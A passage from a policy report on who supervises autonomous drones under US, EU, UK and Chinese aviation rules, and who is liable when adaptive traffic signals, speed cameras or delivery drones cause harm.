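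A contract also protects the public only indirectly. A pedestrian who gets too little time to cross usually can't enforce the city's agreement with its supplier, and may not be allowed to see it. Publishing the test results and the list of approved changes would let residents check whether the city is using its powers under the contract.

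## Who must be in charge of an autonomous drone under aviation rules?

Aviation law has traditionally put one person, the pilot, in charge of each flight, and American rules for small drones still do this. For flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), however, the FAA proposes to hold a company responsible. The company would have supervisors on its staff, and software would do most of the pilot's work. European law requires a remote pilot for most flights, but in some cases a company can operate without one if it gives the pilot's duties to someone else.

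### One pilot, one drone, in plain sight

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations has governed most commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) since 2016. Each flight must have a remote pilot who holds an FAA certificate and has final authority over the flight. The certificate requires a written test on airspace and regulations, but no flying test. Someone on the ground, usually the pilot, must be able to see the drone without binoculars throughout the flight, and a pilot may fly only one drone at a time.

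Part 107 allows automation. A pilot can load a route and let the software fly it, as long as the pilot can still direct the drone to keep it within the rules. This puts the pilot on the loop. In the rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2016), the FAA treats the limit of one drone per pilot as a protection against losing control, alongside speed limits and geofencing. The limit makes sense for a pilot watching the sky, who can't follow two drones in different directions, but it is harder to justify for one watching a map on a screen.

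Companies need an FAA waiver to fly drones out of the pilot's sight or to have one pilot fly several at once. Delivery companies usually also need an exemption and an air carrier certificate. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, argues that this patchwork has allowed innovative uses but kept them from growing. The patchwork is also hard for outsiders to follow, because a resident who wants to know who is supervising the drones over a particular suburb, and under what conditions, has to track down the documents for the company flying them.

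### From the pilot to the company

The FAA published Part 108, its proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in August 2025, almost 11 months after its legal deadline. It had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026. Ryan reports that the White House had been reviewing the rule since 10 July and that the law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it. Until a final rule takes effect, companies still need waivers and exemptions for these flights. The rest of this section describes the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

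Part 108 would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying at or below 400 feet. They could not carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Nobody in the company operating the drones would need a pilot's certificate. In preamble passages quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the FAA explains that these flights depend more on technology than on human intervention, so it wants to move some responsibilities "from individuals to organizations".

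| Responsibility | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority over the flight | Remote pilot | Operations supervisor, for the company's whole fleet |
| Watching the flight | Remote pilot or an observer, by eye | Flight coordinator, if the manufacturer's instructions require one |
| Checking that staff are competent | FAA, with a written test | The company |
| Deciding how many drones one person may supervise | FAA: one, unless it grants a waiver | Manufacturer's instructions, with case-by-case review by the FAA |
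| Keeping clear of other aircraft | Remote pilot | Onboard equipment and a traffic service |
| Showing that the drone is airworthy | Remote pilot, with a check before each flight | Manufacturer, with a declaration that the FAA accepts |

The operations supervisor would take over the pilot's legal position in almost the same words. Part 107 describes the remote pilot as "directly responsible" for the flight and its "final authority", and DroneXL quotes the same terms from the preamble to Part 108. But a remote pilot has that authority over one drone in view, while the supervisor would have it over every drone the company flies, most of which the supervisor would never see.

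The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and step in if necessary, and it describes both a coordinator and a supervisor as requirements for certified operators. DroneXL, however, interprets the full text as requiring a supervisor for nearly every operator, but a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. On that reading, a manufacturer could persuade the FAA to accept a drone that flies with nobody watching it.

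The same instructions would set the number of drones per coordinator. A manufacturer knows how often its drones need help, but it can also sell them more easily if they need few staff. It can't know whether a customer will fly in calm suburbs or along a stormy coast. Since the evidence on supervision ratios is thin, the FAA would have to rely largely on case-by-case review to judge whether a ratio is safe.

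A coordinator would need at least five hours of experience with the same make and model in the past year. If those hours were uneventful, they would teach someone how the screens work but very little about failures. The proposed limits would also allow up to 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week, with ten hours of rest before each shift. Those are long hours for a job that is mainly watching.

If something went wrong, the coordinator could change a drone's speed, height or heading with a button or a touchscreen, but could not fly it with a joystick. The FAA would not allow designs that depend on manual flying. Manual control has limited value here because a person steering by video from miles away sees a narrow, delayed picture. A joystick would not have saved the drones in Zurich or Pendleton. At Tolleson, the useful command was to stop the next launch, which requires authority rather than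 flying skill.

### Permits, certificates and crowded places

The FAA would authorise companies through either a permit or a certificate. A permit would last two years and cover smaller operations of one type, such as surveying or crop spraying. For parcel delivery, according to DroneXL, a permit would allow up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each. Companies that want a larger fleet, or delivery drones of up to 110 pounds, would need a certificate. They would have to set up a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing hazards, and accept closer FAA oversight.

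Where a company may fly would depend on population density, which is divided into five categories. A delivery permit would cover areas up to Category 3. Crop-spraying drones, which can weigh the maximum 1,320 pounds, could fly under a permit only over Category 1, the least populated areas. Category 5, the most densely populated, covers places within half a mile of any population-map cell with at least 2,500 people, according to an account on the website of the Cessna 120-140 Association, a club for owners of light aircraft. Drones could generally fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks.

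Companies would also use automated data service providers, which run drone traffic management and might also supply the positions of crewed aircraft. The FAA would approve and regulate these providers under a separate Part 146, and a drone company could act as its own provider. Each provider would have to keep a record of its software revisions, which is sensible because one faulty update could affect the drones of every company it serves.

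### What the move to corporate responsibility changes

Older aviation rules treat equipment as support for the pilot. Commercial UAV News points out that airlines must carry weather radar so that the pilot can see the weather, but the pilot still decides what to do. Under Part 108, the equipment would do most of the flying and the company would be responsible for it.

Accident records give the FAA a good argument for holding companies responsible instead of pilots. The companies set the gap between crane scans at Tolleson, chose the motion sensors in Zurich and installed the software update at Pendleton. Holding a pilot responsible would have punished the person with the least influence over the cause.

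Replacing a certificated pilot with an operations supervisor would also make the person in charge less independent of the company. A pilot has a personal licence at stake and the legal authority to refuse a flight. The supervisor would have comparable authority on paper, but the company would choose that person, judge their competence and pay their salary. Nothing in the FAA's summary suggests that supervisors would have special protection from retaliation if they grounded the fleet on a busy afternoon because one drone had gone missing.

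The proposed test for new drones is weak evidence of safety by itself. DroneXL reports that a model would have to fly for 150 hours without a failure that makes it unsafe. Passing would show only that such failures probably happen less than once in 50 hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, would log 500 hours daily, so the result would be compatible with up to ten dangerous failures a day. Real drones are almost certainly much more reliable than that, but the manufacturer would need other evidence to prove it, such as component tests and records from earlier operations. Part 108 also requires backup power and propulsion.

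The reporting rules are a clear improvement. Companies would have to tell the FAA how many hours each drone had flown, and report unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, failures of traffic services and any flight that caused more than $500 of damage. The FAA could then calculate comparable accident rates. The fact sheet doesn't mention publishing the rates, though, and if they aren't published, only the FAA could compare them.

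### Who gives way when a crewed aircraft is silent?

Drones in the United States currently have to give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this for some of them. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, explains that a Part 108 drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft except in four situations:

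- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the encounter happens in Class B or C airspace, around busier airports
- it happens over a Category 5 population area

Suppose a delivery drone approaches a crop duster that is spraying a field without ADS-B. None of the exceptions applies, so the crop duster's pilot would have to yield. If the crop duster were broadcasting its position, the drone would have to yield. The drone would need equipment to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting only in the last two situations on the list, so it might not know that the crop duster was there.

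The pilot would also be unlikely to see the drone in time. A pilot needs an estimated 12.5 seconds to recognise another aircraft, realise that it is on a collision course and turn away, according to an FAA advisory circular. If the crop duster flies at 120 knots and the drone comes towards it at 60, they are about 1,160 metres apart 12.5 seconds before they meet. At that distance, a drone one metre wide looks as big as a 0.6 mm dot at arm's length. The pilot can't rely on the instruments either, because drones broadcast their position by Remote ID, a separate signal that crewed aircraft can't receive, according to DroneXL.

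More than half of about 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters warned that rules that vary by area would confuse pilots. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) says many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft, including silent ones, according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*. Several pilots' groups accept portable position broadcasters as extra protection but not as a replacement for ADS-B.

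Drone companies reply that a broadcast is the most reliable way to find an aircraft. AVweb quotes AUVSI as calling devices derived from ADS-B the "most mature, interoperable, and immediately deployable baseline". Some companies also warned the FAA against requiring every drone to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, saying this would add complexity and limit their flights. Other commenters told the FAA that the necessary sensors are prohibitively expensive and have not been shown to improve safety.

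The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose this because of the cost. Portable devices would be cheaper, and interest in them led the FAA to reopen the comment period for two weeks in January 2026. It asked which devices exist, how soon others could reach the market and whether they can warn the pilot when they stop working.

The warning matters more than its place in a list of technical questions suggests, because a crop duster's broadcaster could fail without the pilot noticing. The drone would no longer detect the aircraft, and the aircraft would immediately lose its right of way, but the pilot would still expect the drone to yield. A light on the device would make this less likely, but only if the pilot had time to look at it while flying a few metres above a field.

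GAO's findings weaken the case for the FAA's original proposal. GAO found that the FAA had not identified the further steps needed for two-way communication between drones and crewed aircraft. Pilots can yield only to drones they know are there, so until crewed aircraft can receive the drones' positions, the proposed rule would give the duty to yield to pilots who often can't carry it out. GAO's findings don't settle who should pay for the missing equipment.

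According to DroneXL, the FAA proposes that the right-of-way rules would not apply to drones within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, where it expects no crewed aircraft. The drones would need no detection equipment there, but the company would need the infrastructure owner's permission. This is a useful safeguard because the owner usually knows when its own inspection helicopters are flying.

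### Three categories in the European Union

The EU sorts drone flights by risk. Its main operating rules, in Implementing Regulation 2019/947, divide them into three categories.

| Category | Typical flight | Permission | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, in sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds | None for the individual flight | No |
| Specific | Parcel delivery out of sight | Usually an authorisation for the operator, after a risk assessment with a method such as SORA | Yes, if the authority accepts the risk assessment |
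| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large drone over crowds | Certification of the drone and the operator, and a pilot's licence where the rules require one | Yes, in principle |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in advertising. The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A delivery drone that plans its own route and picks its own landing spot is therefore automatic, in EASA's terms, as long as a pilot can still tell it to hold or land. According to EASA's guidance, such a drone doesn't legally become autonomous if it loses its radio link in flight, even though nobody can control it.

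The definition depends only on whether the pilot can intervene, regardless of whether intervention would help. The flight director in Zurich could send commands until the motors stopped, so the flight counted as having a pilot in control, but he had no information that would have led him to send any. To judge whether a person is really in charge, an authority has to examine the screens, the alarms and the time available. It can do most of this when it reviews the risk assessment.

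For a truly autonomous flight in the specific category, the operator doesn't have to name a remote pilot, but its procedures must assign the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight. A company applying for authorisation also names an accountable manager. This closely resembles the American plan for an operations supervisor, but in Europe a remote pilot is still the norm and the company has to justify operating without one.

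Drone traffic management in the EU, called U-space, has had its own regulation since January 2023. In airspace that a country designates as U-space, drone operators must use at least four services, which identify the drones, warn of airspace limits, authorise each flight and report nearby traffic. Providers of these services need certification. If two flight requests conflict, priority goes to emergency and other special flights, and otherwise to the earlier request.

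EU law also requires crewed aircraft in U-space to continuously make their position available electronically if they aren't receiving an air traffic control service. This puts the burden of being visible on their pilots, as the American drone industry would like, but doesn't require them to give way to drones they can't see. The rule is easier to justify for U-space, which covers a few designated areas, than it would be for all low-altitude airspace in the United States. Outside U-space, European drone operators still have to deal with aircraft that broadcast nothing.

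### Why the AI Act leaves drones to aviation law

From December 2027, the AI Act's human oversight rules may apply to a machine-learning traffic controller at a European junction, but they generally won't apply directly to the software of a drone flying over the same junction. The act exempts products covered by EU aviation safety law, including drones and their control equipment, from most of its high-risk rules. However, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new aviation rules about AI.

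This division has practical advantages. Aviation authorities already inspect operators and investigate failures, and a company would gain little from proving the same landing software safe to two regulators. It also causes delay, because the oversight requirements apply to drones only once someone writes them into aviation law.

EASA made its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal would set common standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering how the software is developed and tested, how people work with it, and ethics. Under EASA's approach, the developer of a neural network that recognises people at a landing site, for example, would define the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as the light and the weather, and show that the training and test data cover them. A network trained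 only on data from sunny gardens could not be used to approve a landing in falling snow without further evidence.

EASA divides AI into three levels. The lowest assists a person, the next works in a team with one, and the highest acts with little or no human supervision. The 2025 proposal concentrates on the lower two, which include a camera system that advises a drone pilot. It is least helpful for flights that the EU defines as autonomous. The 2025 document would not by itself impose new duties on a delivery company, because EASA plans a further proposal to apply the common standards to particular parts of aviation.

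### British and Chinese variations

The United Kingdom kept the EU's 2019 drone regulation when it left the bloc. It has since amended the regulation but still uses the same three categories and definition of autonomous operation. It did not adopt the later U-space regulation. The main difference from the EU system is that the Civil Aviation Authority, which still authorises operators, approves private organisations to assess remote pilots and, under the British version of SORA, the technical case for a drone. This spreads the work beyond a small public staff, but a drone company may pay the organisation that assesses it, so the authority has to audit the assessors as well as the operators.

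China's interim regulations on drone flights, in force since January 2024, require drones to give way to all crewed aircraft, whereas the FAA proposes an exception for aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Organisations generally need an operating certificate, and people who fly anything above the two lightest classes need a licence. People who operate ordinary farm drones need no licence, but the manufacturer must train and test them on a government syllabus. A manufacturer is well placed to teach the faults of its own machine, but it has less reason than an independent examiner to fail its customers.

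## Who is liable when an automated decision causes harm?

Aviation and traffic rules put someone in charge of an automated system but don't settle who must pay when the system injures someone. The injured person has to rely on liability law, most of which predates the software. The results vary widely. In England, a bystander hit by a falling drone can claim damages from its owner without proving that anyone was careless. In Colorado, a pedestrian who is hit because the signal gave too little time to cross will probably recover nothing from the city. Few courts appear to have ruled on adaptive or learned traffic software, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about fixed timers, broken lamps and crashed aeroplanes.

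### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a drone crashes onto a parked car because a motor fails. To win a negligence claim, the car's owner has to prove that someone owed a duty of care, failed to meet a reasonable standard, for example by skipping an inspection, and so caused the damage. Under strict liability, the owner only has to prove that the drone fell and did the damage.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. It is usually strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove the defect, which can be just as hard with complex software. If a city was flying the drone that caused the harm, public-authority immunity might defeat the claim against the city, even if its staff had maintained the motor badly.

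### A pedestrian gets too little time to cross

An adaptive signal uses a camera to extend the crossing time for slow walkers. The camera misses a woman with a walking frame, the cross traffic gets a green light while she is still in the road, and a car hits her.

The driver is the obvious first defendant, because a green light doesn't entitle anyone to hit a pedestrian on the crossing. But the driver may have had no chance to stop, or may have too little insurance. The table shows the pedestrian's other options.

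| | Possible defendants | What she must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Colorado) | City, suppliers of the controller and camera | Against the city, an exception to immunity and then negligence; against a supplier, negligence or a defect | The city is immune; the supplier blames the city's settings |
| United Kingdom | Highway authority, suppliers | The authority carelessly created the danger, or the product was defective | The authority had no duty to provide a safer crossing |
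| European Union | Road authority under national law, suppliers under the new product liability directive | Against a supplier, a defect, an injury and a causal link | The product was as safe as people could expect |

Colorado's immunity statute (Justia, *2021 Colorado Code*, 2021) bars tort claims against public bodies unless an exception applies. The exception for traffic signals covers failure to repair a signal "on which conflicting directions are displayed".

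*Lyons v. City of Aurora* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 1999) involved almost the same complaint as the hypothetical case, but with a fixed timer. A car hit Rebecca Lyons at a junction where, she argued, the signals gave pedestrians too little time to cross six lanes. She lost because there was no evidence that the walk signal and the cross traffic's green light had been on at the same time. The statute also rules out claims based solely on inadequate design, and cities have no duty to modernise a junction. The woman with the walking frame would probably lose for the same reasons, since every light showed a permitted colour.

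A city can lose its immunity when a traffic signal fails. In *Sandoval v. City of Colorado Springs* (2026), a driver stopped at a dark signal, assumed that the junction was a four-way stop and pulled out. The cross street still had a green light, and a car hit him. The city argued that the signals didn't conflict, because he could have waited for the other driver to go through. The Colorado Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that no traffic law covered a junction where one road had a dark signal and the other a working one, so drivers couldn't predict what others would do. The ruling removed the city's immunity but did not decide whether the city had been negligent.

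Together, the two cases give Colorado cities a strong legal reason to repair signals and a much weaker one to check whether people have enough time to cross. Adaptive software is more likely to leave people too little time to cross than to cause a signal fault, because the conflict monitor guards against such faults.

The evidence would also differ from that in Lyons. Aurora relied on its engineer, who inspected the signal about six months after the accident and found it running the same 30-second interval the city had set in 1993. An inspection six months later would show almost nothing about how an adaptive signal was timed at the moment of an accident, because the signal may have changed its timing thousands of times since. The claimant would need the log of lamp changes, the camera's detections, the software version and the limits engineers had approved.

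In the United Kingdom, highway authorities must maintain their roads, but the House of Lords held in Gorringe v Calderdale (2004) that this duty does not extend to providing warning signs or markings. A pedestrian injured at a signal-controlled crossing would therefore have a weak argument that the council should have allowed more time to cross. She would do better to argue that the council created the danger by signalling her to cross and then releasing the traffic. The Court of Appeal accepted a related argument in Yetkin v Newham (2010), where bushes planted by the council blocked a pedestrian's view at a signal-controlled crossing. The court cut that pedestrian's damages by 75 per cent because she had crossed against the signal. Someone who set out on a green signal would have a stronger case, but would still have to prove that the council had been careless.

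### Is choosing an algorithm policy or ordinary operation?

Many American states protect a public body's policy judgments from lawsuits under discretionary-function immunity. Design immunity is a narrower protection for a plan that the responsible officials have approved. The limits of immunity vary by state. Texas generally keeps immunity for discretionary acts. In a 2023 case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, a city argued that this covered its choice to fit louvres to some traffic lights and not others. Virginia judges instead ask whether the city was performing a governmental function or a proprietary one, the kind a private company might perform, according to a judgment on Casemine about another junction with one dark and one green signal.

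*Weiss v. Fote* (7 N.Y.2d 579), decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1960, is the closest older case to a dispute over signal timing. Two cars collided in Buffalo, and one of them crushed Pauline Weiss against a fire hydrant just after she had got off a bus. A jury cleared both drivers and blamed the city for leaving only four seconds between the end of one road's green and the start of the other's. The appeal judges reversed the verdict against the city by four votes to three, so Weiss recovered nothing. The majority held that a jury should not second-guess a public body that had studied the same risk and made a reasonable choice. They distinguished such planning from "day-by-day operations", for which a city can be liable. The dissenting judges replied that a city may choose whether to install a signal but must time it carefully if it does.

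The protection depends on an actual study. In 2021, another New York court refused to dismiss a pedestrian's claim over a missing left-turn signal because the city had not shown that it based its decision on a study, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The City Did Not Demonstrate the Absence of a Left Turn Traffic* (2021).

California wrote design immunity into its Government Code in 1963. Section 830.6 gives immunity for a plan that officials approved in advance, or that follows standards they had approved, if there is substantial evidence that approval was reasonable. In *Teall v. City of Cudahy* (1963), the Supreme Court of California quoted the section but did not have to apply it. A truck had hit a seven-year-old girl who could see only a signal meant for other traffic and took it to mean that she could cross. The court let her claim proceed because a city that controls traffic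 with signals can be liable if it creates a danger in doing so.

An adaptive junction involves both planning and operational decisions. Choosing the software, its goals and its minimum crossing time seems to be planning, while each green light seems to be operational, even though no employee chose it. The city could argue that the software replaces a traffic officer, whose live directions may be protected from liability. Pospis Law's *Traffic Agent’s Alleged Negligent Acts Were “Discretionary”, Precluding Liability in Car Accident* (2014) describes a Brooklyn case in which New York City was held immune after a city agent waved a driver through a red light into a collision.

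That comparison is weak because immunity for the agent protects a public employee's judgment, whereas the software applies a formula or a trained network, and no official makes a judgment about that particular green light. The reasoning in Weiss suggests a better test: whether officials studied the risk that caused the injury. If engineers tested a 12.5-second minimum with slow walkers and the software stayed above it, the city has a fair claim to immunity. If they approved the product for its effect on queues and never examined crossing times, they made no safety judgment that a court should respect. A retrained network should need a new study, because the old one examined different behaviour.

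### When the defective product is software

European claimants will often do better against the supplier than against the road authority, whose liability depends on national law. The new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2024), includes software in its definition of a product. A signal controller remains a product after a city fixes it to the pavement. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital under which the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

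The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date one day earlier than first published. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. They lose that defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A supplier who sends a faulty update to a five-year-old controller can therefore be liable for the harm it causes.

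The rules on evidence may matter even more to the woman with the walking frame. She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with a passer-by's video of traffic moving off while she was on the crossing. The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as detector logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the supplier doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if there was an obvious malfunction, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's logging or oversight requirements might qualify.

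Even with full disclosure, a neural network may be too complex for a claimant to prove exactly what went wrong. If proof is excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The supplier can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence in some circumstances.

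A disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the supplier kept no log, or if only the city has the log and the city isn't a party to the case, the order produces nothing useful. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning, which will be hard without a record of which version was running.

A city can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Retraining a network might count as such a modification. The city could argue that it hasn't put the product into service, because the directive defines that as part of a commercial activity and running public signals isn't one. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation generally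 ends ten years after the product went on the market, which is a short time for roadside equipment, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The lack of such a law matters most for claims against users of AI, such as a city that ignored warnings about its cameras, because the product rules are aimed at manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain.

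### A sign and a camera disagree

Speed cameras in England have applied an old limit after the sign changed. If a sign changed from 40 to 60 mph and the camera still applied the old limit, a delivery driver passing at 55 could get penalty points, lose his licence and then lose his job. He could get the penalty cancelled and the fine refunded fairly easily once he proved what the sign showed. Recovering several months' lost wages would be much harder, because he suffered no injury or property damage.

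In the United Kingdom, he could sue the road operator, the police or the camera supplier in negligence. He would have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty to protect him from purely financial loss, which English judges accept only in limited situations. The road operator would probably reply that it supplied data to the police and never took responsibility for his earnings. The police would reply that they reasonably relied on an approved camera. He might have a claim for misfeasance in public office if officials kept sending records they knew were false, but not if they made an honest mistake.

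Data protection law may offer a better route in both the UK and the EU. Authorities must keep personal data accurate, and people can claim compensation for damage caused by breaking this rule. The driver would have to show that the false speeding record broke it and led to his loss, while the authority could try to prove that it was in no way responsible for the error. The new product liability directive wouldn't help him, because it covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, along with earnings lost as a result of these.

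An American driver would face immunity again. Colorado's act covers every claim that "could lie in tort", and its signal exception concerns dangerous conditions, not wrongful fines. According to case notes in Justia, the act doesn't bar federal civil rights claims or claims under the state constitution's due process clause. Under federal law, though, carelessness alone doesn't violate due process, so he would need evidence that officials knew of the fault and kept issuing fines. He could also sue a private camera contractor, which would probably argue that it owed him no duty over purely financial losses.

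All these claims depend on a record of the sign that is independent of the camera but synchronised with its clock. The driver also needs the authority's emails and fault reports, because when staff first learned of the problem can determine whether the error was unlucky, negligent or knowing.

### A delivery drone falls on a bystander

| | Possible defendants | What the bystander must prove | Likely defence |
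|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The drone's owner, or a long-term hirer | The drone or its load caused the damage during flight, take-off or landing | The bystander's own negligence contributed |
| European Union | Owner or operator under national law; manufacturer | National rules vary, often without proof of fault; against the manufacturer, a defect | The bystander was at fault, or the drone was not defective |
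| United States | Delivery company, manufacturer, maintenance contractor | In most states, negligence or a product defect | The company followed FAA conditions and could not have foreseen the failure |

British law is simplest for the bystander. Section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982* makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence or intention, and drones are generally treated as aircraft for this purpose. An injured bystander therefore doesn't have to explain why a drone's software stopped its motors. The owner is also liable for damage caused by a parcel that falls from the drone. If another party, such as the manufacturer, was legally at fault, the owner can recover the money from that party, so the technical evidence matters mainly in this later dispute between companies.

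The protection also covers people the aircraft does not hit. Villagers living near the site of a cargo plane crash by Stansted airport sued under section 76 (judgment published by Old Square Chambers, 2020). The court held that psychiatric injury was recoverable, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Psychiatric injury can be claimed*. If a drone fell beside a kindergarten group in England, as one did in Zurich, a teacher who developed a recognised psychiatric illness might have a claim.

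Leasing complicates who counts as the owner. If the owner hires out the aircraft for more than 14 days and employs none of its crew, the hirer takes over the liability. Parliament wrote this rule for aeroplanes with people on board. A drone company that leases its aircraft to a supermarket but supplies the remote supervisor could face a dispute over whether that supervisor counts as crew, so the bystander would be wise to sue both the drone company and the supermarket.

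The EU has no single liability rule for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Ireland's *Air Navigation and Transport Act, 1936* (Irish Statute Book, 1936) adopted strict liability in wording close to the British section, and Germany also holds an aircraft's keeper liable without proof of fault. EU Regulation 785/2004 requires operators of aircraft lighter than 500 kg, including commercial drones, to insure each accident for at least 750,000 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly €900,000. It exempts model aircraft under 20 kg. The minimum would cover most minor accidents, but if a drone severely injured three people whose care cost €500,000 each, the bill would exceed it by about €600,000.

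In the United States, an injured bystander usually has to prove negligence under state law, although a few states, including New Jersey, still have older statutes that make aircraft owners strictly liable. Breaking an FAA rule can be strong evidence of negligence. A jury may also infer negligence from the accident itself if the defendant controlled the drone and such accidents don't normally happen without negligence. The company could respond that a bird hit a propeller, and the bystander would then need flight logs, maintenance records, the software's update history and earlier fault reports, nearly all of which the company holds. American courts can order disclosure before trial, but the process is expensive. Judges also disagree on whether software by itself is a product under product liability law.

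The proposed Part 108, which would replace the pilot with a company's operations supervisor, wouldn't remove this burden of proof. Federal rules also don't require liability insurance for ordinary flights under Part 107, so a bystander hurt by a small operator could win a judgment that the operator can't pay.

### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person beside an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had only limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her subject is how the public and the press assign blame, not legal liability, but she expects those perceptions to influence courts and official reports.

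One of her main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again when the pilots began to correct it. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze. Investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the pilots' training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

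On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Each was fined €225,000, the maximum. Both companies plan to appeal (Newsday, 2026), and Airbus (2026) says the ruling contradicts the position of the public prosecutors. The conviction shows that a court can look beyond the pilots when assigning blame, but it came almost 17 years after the crash and may be overturned.

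Elish's example of a self-driving Uber car fits her argument better. The car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software misidentified her. Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off at the time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking down before the crash, so she wasn't blameless, but only she faced a criminal penalty.

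Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error caused massive overdoses in patients in the 1980s. The press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the error to the software. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it using the information on screen.

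Cities that appoint someone to watch a traffic system, including under Article 14 of the AI Act, should worry that this person could be blamed unfairly. If one operator covers hundreds of junctions, a log entry showing that an alert appeared on her screen can make her look negligent even if she had 40 other alerts to deal with. But some blame is fair when the operator had time to act, as the pilot of the Orlando drone light show did before the launch, when he could have checked the files and settings that later failed.

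The most direct answer is to make the company that runs the system liable. As under section 76, a bystander then doesn't have to prove that a supervisor made a mistake, and employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence anyway. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes an injured person by arguing that someone else, such as an operator, failed to step in. Neither rule prevents the company from dismissing the operator or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Compulsory insurance gets victims paid, but it doesn't protect an employee's job or licence either.

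Event logs can protect operators if they record what the person could see as well as what the machine did. The Zurich drone's log alone would have suggested that the flight director missed a warning, but investigators also checked what his screen displayed.

Independent investigators can make that kind of comparison because they don't have to defend the company or win damages, but they don't examine every accident. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions on probable cause from civil trials for damages, to keep safety work separate from disputes over money. An injured person can use the investigators' factual findings but has to pay experts to establish the cause again.
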